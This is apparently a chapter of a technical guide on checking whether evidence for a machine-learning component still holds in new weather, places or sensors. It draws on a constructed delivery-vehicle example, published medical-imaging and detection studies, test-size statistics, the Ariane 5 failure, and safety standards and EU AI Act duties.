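EASA's guidance already asks for much of this tracing. EASA wrote Issue 2 of its concept paper, the latest issue in final form, for machine learning that assists people or works together with them. Christensen and colleagues quote several of its objectives for the applicant, the company that seeks approval:

- define the parameters of the component's ODD and trace them to those of the wider operational domain (DA-03);
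- set quality requirements for the training, test and verification data (DA-04);
- validate those requirements (DA-07);
- confirm that both the ODD and the data sets are appropriate (DM-08);
- verify that the trained model is stable over the whole ODD (LM-12).

DM-08 is the objective that a domain derived only from data can't satisfy. Christensen and colleagues concede that, without an independent statement of what belongs in the domain, their tool does not establish that the domain is appropriate. They also match each of these objectives to counterparts in the proposed Issue 03. Unless the final text changes, the main difference on these points for an applicant who has followed Issue 2 will be the numbering.

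Proposed Issue 03 is the last concept paper that EASA plans under its current AI roadmap. Its consultation closed in August, and EASA (2026) still called it a proposal in a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities.

Formal rules are following separately. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, EASA's notice NPA 2025-07 offers technical guidance on trustworthy AI in line with the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A second notice is meant to add this generic framework to the regulations for particular branches of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2026) expected that notice during 2026.

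SAE International and EUROCAE, a European body for aviation equipment standards, are jointly developing the industry standard, which SAE numbers ARP6983 and EUROCAE numbers ED-324. Kaakai and colleagues wrote their data categories as reference terms for it. In 2025, Pai described the committees' work as unpublished. In 2026, Valot and colleagues called the standard "on-going" and cited a 2025 consultation draft. A developer who relies on the categories should check them against the final text once it is published.

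Valot and colleagues note that the draft does not currently cover unsupervised learning, in which a model learns from data without labelled answers. This gap matters for inputs that are inside the stated ranges but outside the distribution. The range check is part of the component they develop under the draft, but the model meant to recognise an unfamiliar combination of ordinary values uses unsupervised learning, so the draft does not cover it.

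## Testing the model for new weather, a new place or a new sensor

Suppose that tests have since supported the specimen ODD, and the operator of the delivery vehicle now wants to run it in a third city, a port with a level, cobbled quay and fog on some mornings. The vehicle and its numbers are still invented. The supplier has also stopped making the old camera, and the replacement has a wider lens. Some of the evidence from the first two cities still applies, and the operator has to work out which.

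### A procedure for a proposed deployment

1. List every attribute that could differ between the validated conditions and the new ones, including equipment and software versions. Write down the old and new values.
2. For each difference, ask whether it can change the model's input, the way the rest of the system uses the output, or both.
3. Decide which existing evidence carries over, and record the reason.
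4. Test the model on the differences that reach its input. Separately, test the whole system on every difference that affects either the model or anything that relies on it.
5. Weight the failure rates by how often each condition will occur, and check the rate in each condition on its own as well.
6. Accept the deployment, restrict it, adapt the system and test it again, or refuse.

The first four steps could give the following table for the port.

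| Difference (constructed example) | Effect on the image | Effect on the rest of the vehicle | Evidence that carries over | New test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog on some mornings, where there was none | Less contrast, especially far away | Damp road | Brake tests on wet asphalt | Detection in fog at each distance |
| Focal length of 800 pixels instead of 1,000 | A person at 45 m is 30 pixels tall instead of 38 | The distance formula needs the new value | Old results for people at 56 m, who were also 30 pixels tall, if the new image is as sharp | Detection at each distance; computed distances against a tape measure |
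| Wet cobbles as well as wet asphalt | Little | Longer stopping distance | Detection results | Brake tests on the quay |
| Slopes of up to 3% instead of 5% | Nothing new | Nothing new | Everything | None |

The list in step 1 may need to be very detailed. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covers 498 X-ray systems, which make up most of the systems in the UK's breast screening programme. It found that they differed in components, image-processing version, processing settings and dose level. A hospital that recorded only the manufacturer of its machine would miss most of these differences. The audit used the data stored with each image and did not measure the effect on any AI software.

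For step 3, the operator has to test the model's performance on the new images, because a small measured difference from the old images does not guarantee that the old evidence still applies. In *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021), models that find dividing cells in tumour images did much worse on a scanner they had not trained on, but a standard measure of the distance between the two sets of images did not reflect the loss.

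Step 4 includes two kinds of test because either can pass while the other fails. Wet cobbles could cause the same kind of accident as the wet slope, even with the detector's score unchanged. If the cobbles limit the vehicle's deceleration to 2 m/s², stopping from 13 m/s, the speed the ODD allows on wet roads, takes 13 + 13² / (2 × 2), or 55 m. The vehicle would reach a pedestrian 45 m away at 6.4 m/s.

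Fog might prevent a detector from finding anybody beyond 25 m, which would ruin its score. But a vehicle travelling at 9 m/s on wet asphalt needs only 22.5 m to stop, so it could still be safe.

### Weather and darkness

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five object detectors on 12,424 street images taken in clear daylight. They then tested the detectors, without further training, on images from another collection taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Their main score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. The table gives the range of relative losses across the five detectors.

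| Condition | Test images | Loss, average of four classes | Loss, people | Loss, cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 490 | 0–3% | 9–13% | 0–11% |
| Rain | 1,661 | 19–35% | 21–27% | 6–15% |
| Snow | 496 | 16–24% | 1–11% | 0–0.5% |
| Night | 487 | 50–63% | 35–49% | 22–34% |

The average for fog is misleading. It gives cars, buses, trucks and people equal weight, even though the fog images contain only 23 buses, which the detectors happened to find more easily than buses in clear weather. The smallest detector's average score did not change in fog, but its score for people fell by 13%. An operator concerned mainly with pedestrians should use the score for people rather than the average.

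These outputs did become wrong. One of the best detectors found 55% of the people in clear daylight, 42% in rain and 36% at night. Its confidence scores did not reveal the decline, because they still matched how often its detections were right about as well as before. This match, called calibration, covers only the objects a detector reports, so missed pedestrians do not affect it.

The study cannot show how much of the loss the weather caused, because the streets and cameras also changed. Clear-weather images from the second collection would have separated the effect of the weather from that of changing collections. The average loss in fog was near zero, which suggests that changing collections did little damage by itself. However, if the second collection was easier, it could have hidden part of the fog's effect.

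Some of the performance loss in bad weather may come from the threshold, the confidence score above which the system accepts a detection. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, left a detector unchanged and set its threshold so that it would miss at most 20% of objects. On one bad-weather dataset, a single threshold missed 25% in fog. Separate thresholds kept misses below 20% in fog, rain, snow and sand, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. The detector's scores in fog were therefore still useful when the threshold was set for fog.

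Darkness was harder to correct. On a second dataset, a threshold chosen for clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Taylor and colleagues could bring the misses back down to 20%, but only by accepting between 43 and 117 false alarms per image. A delivery vehicle that braked for all of them would make little progress. The scores at night don't separate real objects from clutter well enough for any threshold to work.

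A detector can score better in worse weather. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (Yang and Bos, 2026) tested five detectors on two snowy datasets recorded with lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Detection of cars tended to improve as the snowfall became heavier. Removing the reflections from falling snow improved performance further on the dataset with more snow, by 6.72% on average, so the snowflakes themselves did harm. But cars in the heavier snow also returned more laser points, which made them easier to find. Yang and Bos suspect that snow lying on a car enlarges its surface and scatters the laser more evenly, but they have not yet verified this.

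A developer who simply compared light and heavy snow could have concluded that heavy snow helps the detector. To avoid this mistake, a tester should record each object's distance and size, and compare objects that are similar in both.

None of these studies measured whether a vehicle could stop. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes how the robotaxi company treats the two problems together. The company first defines categories of winter conditions, from light dustings to icy streets. It then validates its system on public roads, closed courses and in simulation, and sets rules for when the vehicles may operate. When a vehicle detects lower traction, it adjusts its speed, acceleration and braking. The post gives no measured results, so it is evidence of a sensible procedure but not of the vehicles' safety in snow.

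### A new hospital, or the same one later

The best recent evidence on moving a model to a new place comes from breast screening. A team that included Google researchers tested Google's mammography software on images of 115,973 women from five UK screening services (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*). The software flagged 54.1% of the women who had cancer or developed it within 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. It correctly cleared 94.3% of the other women, compared with 95.2% for the reader. Performance held up at all five services, although they differed in equipment and working practices.

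It probably helped that the developers had trained the model on images from many countries, sites and manufacturers, and had chosen a separate threshold for each service using that service's earlier cases. The evidence therefore supports using this model at a new service with a local threshold, but it doesn't show that one threshold would have worked everywhere.

In late 2023 and early 2024, the researchers ran the software at two of the same services without letting it influence anyone's care. They set its initial thresholds from the older images, most of which dated from 2016. At the first service, the software would have called back 11.3% of women for further tests, compared with 3.8% for the first human reader. At the second, the figures were 12.3% and 5.3%.

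Most of the alarms were false, but the model had not become worse at ranking the images. Kelly and colleagues measured the ranking with the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a breast with cancer gets a higher score than one without. The AUC was 0.98 on both the old and new images. But the scores had shifted, so a threshold that suited the old images flagged too many of the new ones.

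After about two weeks, the researchers raised the thresholds. The software's call-back rate fell to 6.7% at the first service and 10% at the second, while the human rate was 4.7% at both. Their target was at most two percentage points above the human rate, so the correction met it at the first service but missed it by about three points at the second. They attribute the shift to newer X-ray machines, stricter human readers and a different mix of cases, none of which an operator would have counted as a change of place if "place" meant only the address.

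Other evidence on new hospitals is mixed. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviews six studies that report results from both the original hospitals and new ones. In three of them, the main score fell slightly or moderately. AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.90 in the first and from 0.95 to 0.91 in the second, and accuracy fell from 92.3% to 91.1% in the third. In the first study, however, sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the model identifies, fell from 87.9% to 83.4%, so the share it missed rose by more than a third. Specificity, the share of other patients it correctly clears, rose from 87.2% to 91.2%. This pattern resembles a shift in scores relative to a fixed threshold, which hardly affects the AUC.

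*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* describes a Dutch study of 107 patients at three centres. Models that graded prostate tumours had an average AUC of 0.75 on familiar data and 0.54 on unfamiliar data. Guessing gives 0.5, so the outputs on unfamiliar data were nearly worthless, and changing the threshold could not have fixed them.

Published successes may also give too favourable a picture. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that only 18.8% of studies tested their model on external data, and suggests that groups with stronger models may be keener to do so. In 2021, Wong and colleagues reported that, in external validation, Epic's sepsis model identified patients with sepsis much less well than its developer had claimed. Hospitals now have more reason to ask for results from their own patients, as Kelly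 and colleagues' local thresholds illustrate.

### A new camera, scanner or mounting

*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) compares a commercial product's performance on three X-ray machines in one Swiss screening programme. The product scored each of 22,673 examinations from 0 to 100. The researchers first chose a threshold of 23, which gave the best combined sensitivity and specificity across all three machines, and then chose the best threshold for each machine.

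| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 11,773 | 5,136 | 5,764 |
| Median score | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Sensitivity with the common threshold of 23 | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Best threshold for the machine | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Sensitivity with that threshold | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |

The common threshold missed 12 of the 35 cancers among women examined on the Philips machine, and the lower one missed 8. So part of the problem was misuse of scores that ran lower on this machine, and part was a loss of performance that a new threshold didn't fix. A company executive told the researchers that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which may explain the loss.

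The counts are small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 65.7% runs from 47.8% to 80.9%. Blum and colleagues also chose the thresholds on the same examinations they used to measure performance, so the 77.1% probably overstates performance a little. They still conclude that some machines need their own threshold and that it may be better not to use the software on others.

Switching to a different machine from the same manufacturer can change the software's results. Kelly and colleagues found that their software performed much the same on Hologic, GE and Siemens machines overall, but among the Hologic machines it would have called back 10.9% of women examined on a newer model and 6.3% on an older one. The older model accounted for 77,840 examinations and the newer one for 4,692, so the average for the two was about 6.6%, which would have hidden the newer model's higher rate until a clinic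 replaced its machines.

A comparison between machines is clearer if each patient or sample goes through all of them. In pathology, where scanners turn glass slides into digital images, *SCORPION* (2025) provides 480 tissue samples, each imaged on five scanners. Any disagreement between a model's outputs for the same tissue then comes from the scanners, not patient differences. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites another such study, in which the AUC stayed largely stable across scanners but the calibration of the scores shifted.

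Earlier results show why researchers now build such datasets. In Aubreville's 2021 comparison, on breast tumours from 200 patients, models trained and tested on the same scanner had an average F1 score, which combines missed cells and false alarms, of 0.683. The average fell to 0.325 when models were trained on a single different scanner. In 2018, De Fauw and colleagues found that their system for reading retinal scans did badly on a second type of scanner. After they retrained only its first stage, which maps the tissue, the system worked on both.

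The size of the loss depends on the kind of scan. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) reports a loss in 11 of 14 comparisons. The loss was worst for MRI and minimal for CT. But even MRI models can work well on new scanners if they are trained on varied enough data. *State of the art review of AI in renal imaging* describes a model for outlining kidneys and livers that Woznicki and colleagues trained on 992 MRI scans from multiple sites. On scans from other centres and 40 scanners, its outlines scored between 0.92 and 0.96 for overlap with the reference outlines, where 1 is perfect.

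*UrbanVGGT* (2026) reports a small measurement that matches the constructed case of the lowered camera. The method estimates pavement width from street photographs and needs the camera's height to convert proportions into metres. The researchers kept the photographs the same and varied only the height that the software assumed.

| Assumed camera height | Average bias in width | Estimates within 0.5 m of the true width |
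|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | −0.38 m | 65.5% |
| 2.5 m | −0.06 m | 95.5% |
| 3.0 m | +0.26 m | 69.1% |

The bias grows by about 0.16 m for every 0.25 m added to the assumed height, as simple geometry predicts. The model's outputs for the photographs were correct and did not change, so the bias comes entirely from misusing them, and entering the right height removes it.

Moving a camera can also change which objects the model detects. *A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception and Evaluation Testbed* (2026) reports simulations of a camera at a road junction, at heights from 1.5 to 7.5 m and a range of angles. Sensitivity reached 90.6% at 1.5 m with the camera pointing steeply down, and it declined above 5 m because people and bicycles became smaller in the image. Correcting the height in a formula would not recover the objects that such a detector misses, so a team that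 moves a camera has to check both the formula and the detections.

### Weighting failures by exposure

Step 5 of the procedure combines the results. Define a failure as an encounter in which the delivery vehicle doesn't stop in time for a pedestrian in its path, and suppose that the failure rate is 0.0001 in the validated conditions and 0.005 in fog. If 3% of encounters happen in fog, the overall rate is

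0.97 × 0.0001 + 0.03 × 0.005 = 0.000097 + 0.00015 = 0.000247,

or about 0.00025. Fog accounts for 3% of the encounters but 61% of the failures. A safety requirement that allowed an overall rate of 0.0003 would pass this vehicle, even though a pedestrian who meets it in fog runs 50 times the usual risk. The operator therefore needs a limit for each condition as well as an overall one.

The overall rate also depends on the mix of weather. If 30% of encounters in another port took place in fog, the same vehicle would have an overall rate of 0.7 × 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.005, or 0.00157, more than six times the rate in the first port.

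### How many tests are enough

Suppose that the operator requires a failure rate below 0.001 in fog. If the true rate were exactly 0.001, the chance of n independent encounters without a failure would be 0.999ⁿ. The operator needs enough encounters to make that chance no more than 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995.

About 3,000 encounters in fog without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.001. The number needed is roughly 3 divided by the limit on the failure rate. If the model fails once during the tests, the number rises to about 4,700.

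The encounters must all take place in fog. If the operator sampled 3,000 encounters at random from ordinary use, only about 90 would be foggy. Ninety encounters without a failure show only that the failure rate in fog is below 3.3%.

A vehicle that comfortably meets the requirement can still fail this test. If its true failure rate is 0.0005, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 encounters without a failure, and at a rate of 0.0001 the chance is 74%. A failed test therefore doesn't prove that the vehicle is unsafe in fog, and the operator should decide beforehand how many more encounters to collect if a failure occurs. Adding encounters after each failure until the results look acceptable would undermine the 95% confidence level.

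Consecutive video frames show the same pedestrian in the same coat in the same patch of fog. If the detector misses her in one frame, it will probably miss her in the next, so the second frame adds very little information. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 3,000 frames in 100 seconds, but they provide much less information than 3,000 independent samples.

A rough correction is to divide the number of frames by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per encounter and ρ is the correlation between the results of two frames from the same encounter. If the operator has 100 encounters of 30 frames each, with a correlation of 0.9, the 3,000 frames count as 3,000 / (1 + 29 × 0.9), or about 111 independent frames. If none of the 3,000 contains a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 2.7%, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent frames would give.

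Separate encounters can be dependent too. Taylor and colleagues note that weather persists for minutes, so the images a vehicle captures at a given time are not random draws from the test collection. If the delivery vehicle meets 200 pedestrians a day on 250 working days a year, and there is fog 3% of the time, collecting 3,000 encounters in fog would take two years. Those encounters would come from the equivalent of only 15 foggy days. If the fog was thin on all of those days, the tests would provide little evidence of how the model performs in thick fog. It would be better for the operator to collect fewer encounters per day on more foggy days, perhaps by testing in a foggier town, and to report both the number of days and the number of encounters.

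Medicine has the same difficulty with rare diseases. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring a screening model's sensitivity to within five percentage points takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each patient group, or roughly 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. Their trial at the two services produced 9,266 usable examinations and 73 cancers. This was enough to show that the software was flagging too many women for recall, but too few to compare its performance between groups. A hospital can check the alarm rate within weeks, but checking for missed cancers takes far longer.

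### What simulation can replace

Simulation is most useful for the parts of the system where engineers understand the physics. Once someone has measured the friction of the wet quay, a program can feed the braking software correct detections at every speed and distance, and find each combination in which the vehicle stops too late. It can run thousands of these tests without endangering anybody, and change one attribute while holding the others fixed. The operator can learn most of what they need to know about the cobbles this way.

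Simulation can also test dangerous situations far more often than they occur. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, recommends sampling this way, then weighting each result by how likely the situation is in real use. In his example of a system that detects runways, 57.2% of the samples fell in regions where the system fails, compared with 0.6% for ordinary random sampling. After weighting, the estimated probability of failure was 0.0058.

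For the delivery vehicle, the operator might simulate 10,000 encounters and put 6,000 of them in fog. Fog makes up 60% of the simulation but 3% of real use, so each failure in fog gets a weight of 0.03 / 0.6, or 0.05. Thirty failures in fog would contribute 30 × 0.05 / 10,000, or 0.00015, to the overall rate, the same as in the earlier calculation. Random sampling would have produced about 300 foggy encounters and perhaps one or two failures, too few for a stable estimate. But the weight depends on the 3% figure, which has to come from weather records. If fog actually makes up 6% of use, the estimate of fog's contribution is half what it should be.

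Simulated images are weaker evidence about the detector. The National Academies call the mismatch between simulated training data and real conditions "sim-to-real shift", and a similar mismatch can make a test unreliable. Simulated fog, for instance, may omit whatever confuses the model. Yang and Bos point out that lidar snow simulations mostly model the flakes in the air and leave out the snow lying on cars and streets. These simulations typically predict that detection gets steadily worse as snowfall increases, but on the two real datasets detection tended to improve.

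The operator can check the simulator by recording a few dozen real encounters in fog, recreating each one in simulation and comparing the distances at which the detector first marks the pedestrian. If the real and simulated distances agree closely, simulated encounters can help cover speeds and positions between those recorded. They still can't count towards the 3,000 independent encounters, because they all share the simulator's assumptions about fog, and an error in those assumptions would affect every one of them.

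### Accept, restrict, adapt or refuse

For the port, the operator can make a separate decision about each difference. It can accept the gentler slopes without further tests.

The vehicle needs a speed limit on wet cobbles. At 11 m/s, it takes 11 + 11² / (2 × 2), or 41.3 m, to stop there, which is within the 42.6 m left after allowing for the tolerances of the camera bracket and the map. A limit of 11 m/s on the wet quay is therefore enough if the brake tests confirm the deceleration of 2 m/s².

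The developer has to change the focal length in the distance formula from 1,000 to 800 to match the new lens. Otherwise, the software would overestimate every distance by 25%, the same error as with the lowered camera. Correcting the formula doesn't make distant people any larger in the image, so the developer still has to test the detector on people 30 pixels tall, and retrain it or lower the vehicle's speed if it misses too many.

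An adapted system needs a test on fresh data, as does a narrowed domain. Kelly and colleagues used data from the later weeks of their trial and found that the new threshold at the second service was still too low.

For fog, the assumed failure rate of 0.005 is five times the limit, so the operator should refuse to operate in it for now. This would eliminate 3% of the deliveries and more than half of the expected failures. Slowing to 9 m/s might make fog acceptable, but the operator would need about 3,000 new encounters at that speed to show that the detector reliably finds people at 25 m. Excluding fog also requires a way to detect it. Taylor and colleagues found that their camera-based estimators could not reliably identify fog, so the operator may need a separate visibility sensor.

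## Recording assumptions about the deployment context

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up less than 40 seconds after its main engine started. Its guidance equipment was almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. The software was conventional and used no machine learning, but few inquiries have traced so closely how a project can lose track of an assumption about the conditions of use. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the inquiry board's report, describes what the designers assumed and why nobody checked those assumptions.

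The equipment measured the rocket's attitude and movement. One of its functions aligned the sensors before lift-off and calculated horizontal bias, which is related to horizontal velocity. The software converted this value from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which can't be larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4, so the value became too large to convert. The active unit and its backup ran the same software, so both shut down. The active unit then transmitted diagnostic data. The main computer treated it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

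The alignment function served no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that, if the countdown was held late, engineers could restart it without repeating the alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

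The developers had noticed that seven variables could overflow in this way. They protected four and left three unprotected, including horizontal bias, to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They reasoned that the three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. For horizontal bias this was true on Ariane 4's flight path, but Lions found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check it.

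The project partners had agreed to this decision at several contractual levels. But the board found no reference to its justification in the source code, and concluded that the volume of documents had unintentionally hidden the decision from outside reviewers.

Later checks missed the problem because each relied on earlier decisions or documents. The partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the equipment's requirements, so the supplier didn't test against it. The specification listed no restrictions on use that anyone could have compared with the new trajectory. In 1992 the project decided to use simulated guidance units in its full-flight simulations, partly because the real ones counted as already qualified. After the accident, investigators ran the software with the actual trajectory, and it failed the same way.

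The loss of Ariane 5 differs from the accident on the wet slope in that the guidance units stopped working, whereas the pedestrian detector did not. But the units shut down exactly as their specification required, in response to a number that resulted from the new rocket's flight path.

The board recommended that the project state every restriction on use, identify the implicit assumptions in the code and its justification documents, and include trajectory data in specifications and tests. It also wanted outside reviewers to examine the substance of the arguments rather than confirm that verification had taken place. This is still good advice for machine-learning projects.

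### Suppliers and integrators

A supplier often has to build a part before it knows where the part will go. ISO 26262 calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down the requirements and surroundings it assumes, then develops and tests the part against them. The integrator, the company that puts the part into a vehicle, must confirm that the assumptions hold there. If an assumption fails, the part or the vehicle has to change.

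This divides the work sensibly between supplier and integrator, but the integrator can confirm only the assumptions that the supplier has listed. Because ISO 26262 is about faults, a list written to satisfy it may leave out operating conditions such as rain.

ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, also requires developers to report an ML component's limits. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applies it to a traffic sign detector. The developers define a "semantic" input space, which describes the operating environment as an ODD, and a "syntactic" input space, which describes the data, including image size and resolution. If the detector doesn't fully meet its safety requirements, or meets them for only part of the input space, the developers must report this to whoever is building the rest of the vehicle.

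In the constructed example, the delivery vehicle's developer had only four test pictures of distant pedestrians in dim light. Under ISO/PAS 8800, the developer would have to report that it can't show the detector meets its requirement below 5,000 lux, and the integrator would have to address that limitation.

The software can also enforce some assumptions about the data. Hawkins describes a pre-processing step that rejects images that are too dark or too noisy, so it is safe to assume that the model will never receive one. Rejecting an image can put the vehicle into a safe state.

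The vehicle's designers also have to pass information to the model's developers. One requirement in Hawkins' example is that the detector correctly finds a stop sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 m of it. The 80 m depends on the vehicle's maximum speed and its worst braking on a bad road, but the requirement includes neither number. With a 1-second delay, a vehicle can stop within 80 m from about 85 km/h if it brakes at 5 m/s², but only from about 69 km/h if it brakes at 3 m/s². If an engineer reused the requirement for a faster vehicle, the detector could pass every test and still detect signs too late for the vehicle to stop.

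UL 4600 applies to the whole autonomous product. The developer writes a safety case for it, including the ODD and the assumptions, and an independent assessor reviews it. The developer also defines safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken in service that would show that a claim had stopped being true. For the delivery vehicle, one could be the number of stops per week in which deceleration fell below 3 m/s². These indicators are useful because an assumption that the supplier and integrator agree on at handover can be wrong a year later.

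### Assumptions in a safety argument

Many safety cases use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way of drawing the argument as a diagram. A goal is a claim. A strategy explains how the author divides a goal into smaller ones, and a solution is the evidence at the bottom. Context nodes state the setting in which a claim applies, and assumption nodes state what the author takes to be true without offering support. A fragment for the delivery vehicle, written as text, might be:

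```
Goal G1: The vehicle stops before reaching a pedestrian in its path
  Context C1: The specimen ODD for the second city
  Assumption A1: The brakes achieve 3 m/s² on wet level roads
  Strategy S1: Argue separately about detection and stopping
    Goal G2: The vehicle detects pedestrians at a computed 45 m
      Solution Sn1: Detection tests
    Goal G3: It then stops within 42.6 m
      Solution Sn2: Simulation of the braking software
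```

The simulation behind G3 uses the deceleration in A1, and nothing supports A1. The author could measure that deceleration by braking a real vehicle on a wet road, so A1 should be a goal supported by brake tests. An assumption node is meant for something the author can't establish or another team has to establish, but it can also be used to avoid paying for a test.

AMLAS, a method from the University of York for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems, provides GSN patterns with blanks for the developer to fill in. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method's six stages: scoping, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment.

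The scoping pattern begins with the claim that the component satisfies its safety requirements in the defined environment. Four context nodes refer to descriptions of the environment, the system, the component and the requirements. The single assumption node states that the system safety process has identified the right requirements for the component.

That assumption was false on the wet slope, where detection at 45 m was too late. A team could therefore complete an error-free AMLAS safety case for the detector, and the vehicle would still hit the pedestrian. Paterson and colleagues accept that AMLAS needs to be combined with guidance for the wider system, such as ISO 21448. An assessor who receives only the component's safety case should ask to see whatever supports this node.

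Paterson and colleagues say it may be appropriate to justify that the description in each context node is sufficient, but they leave those justifications out of the pattern to keep it readable. Without a justification, a node that refers to "environment description, version 2" looks the same however much work went into the description.

In the deployment stage, developers keep a deployment assumptions log. It covers the computing hardware, sensor types, software libraries and the inputs the model is likely to receive. The safety case must show that any differences from the log are harmless and that someone will manage violations of the assumptions that occur in use. In one example, the developers train a model with one library, but the vehicle needs a lighter version that stores the model's weights less precisely, so they have to repeat the verification tests on the vehicle's hardware.

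Some assumptions fail without any change in the equipment. Paterson and colleagues describe software that supports the diagnosis of prostate cancer, for which deployment revealed hazards that the original analysis had missed. In one, the software correctly classified a case as positive, but its map of the tissue was under-annotated. Checking only the classification would have missed this problem. The team reconsidered its hazard analysis after the discovery.

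Other teams have used AMLAS for sepsis treatment, emergency braking and wildfire alerts, which is good evidence that people can follow it. It is harder to say whether AMLAS catches more false assumptions than a competent team would find without it. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating the method on case studies and expect qualitative results.

### Model cards

A model card is a short document that a developer publishes with a model. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). It covers the intended uses and users, out-of-scope uses, the evaluation data and measures, and the factors that affect performance. Those factors include the instrument that captured the input and the environment where it was used, so a careful card for the pedestrian detector would specify the camera and the weather conditions.

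Developers don't have to publish a model card unless a contract, a website's rules or a law requires it, and people who download a model don't have to follow its card. Developers also often leave out the parts that matter most for recording assumptions about deployment. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where people share models. They found that developers filled in the training section most consistently and were least likely to fill in the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation.

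Many of those models are hobby projects that will never be used in a vehicle or a hospital, so the result is weak evidence about suppliers of safety-critical parts. It probably also makes the cards look better than they are, because a section counts as filled in even if it is inaccurate or as vague as "performance may vary in some conditions".

A model card also describes a single model, but much of the deployment context concerns other parts of the system. The detector's card could be complete without mentioning the camera's height, which only the distance formula uses.

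### Instructions for use under the EU AI Act

The AI Act turns some of this documentation into a legal duty for high-risk systems. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the provider must supply instructions for use that include:

- the intended purpose;
- the accuracy for which the provider has tested the system, and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it;
- circumstances that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including under reasonably foreseeable misuse;
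- where appropriate, specifications for the input data and performance for particular groups of people;
- where applicable, whatever the deployer needs in order to interpret the output and use it appropriately;
- the hardware and maintenance the system needs.

The fifth item is the most relevant here because it concerns what happens to an output after the model produces it. The provider of a sign reader could satisfy part of it by stating that the reader outputs a number without a unit. Article 26 separately requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to follow the instructions.

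The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines intended purpose to include the specific context and conditions of use given in the instructions, the technical documentation, and promotional or sales materials. If the instructions exclude snow but the brochure shows the product in a snowy street, the provider has described two intended purposes.

Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The provider could easily have foreseen the mistake in the constructed case of the children's ward that borrowed software for adult hospital letters. If the software is a high-risk system, the provider would have to state in the instructions that it is for patients aged 18 or over, and also explain that the dose check uses adult maximums and can miss an overdose in a child.

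These duties don't apply yet. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists the start dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III, which include employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I.

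Even then, Article 13 won't apply directly to the delivery vehicle. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved machinery into Section B of Annex I, which already contained motor vehicles. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to products in that section, and Article 13 isn't one of them. For machinery, the Commission has to add corresponding requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers can't know the exact wording until the Commission has written them.

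A system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Moving an old system to a new place without changing its design may therefore not bring it under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and have until August 2030 to comply.

The amended definition of a safety component covers parts meant to prevent or reduce risk, and parts whose "failure or malfunctioning" endangers people. A component sold as a convenience fits neither description well if its correct output becomes dangerous in a new setting.

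### A record that someone can check

All these documents need the same basic record, which a table or small database can hold. Each record should contain the assumption, the claims that depend on it, the evidence for it, how to check it, who owns it, what happens if it is false, and when to review it. The three records below are for the delivery vehicle under its specimen ODD. The vehicle, tests and people are fictional.

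| Field | Camera height | Road friction | Sign units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The lens is 1.50 m above the road, give or take 3 cm, whether the vehicle is empty or full | The brakes achieve at least 3 m/s² on the level, on every approved street and in any weather the ODD allows | Every speed sign on the approved streets is in mph |
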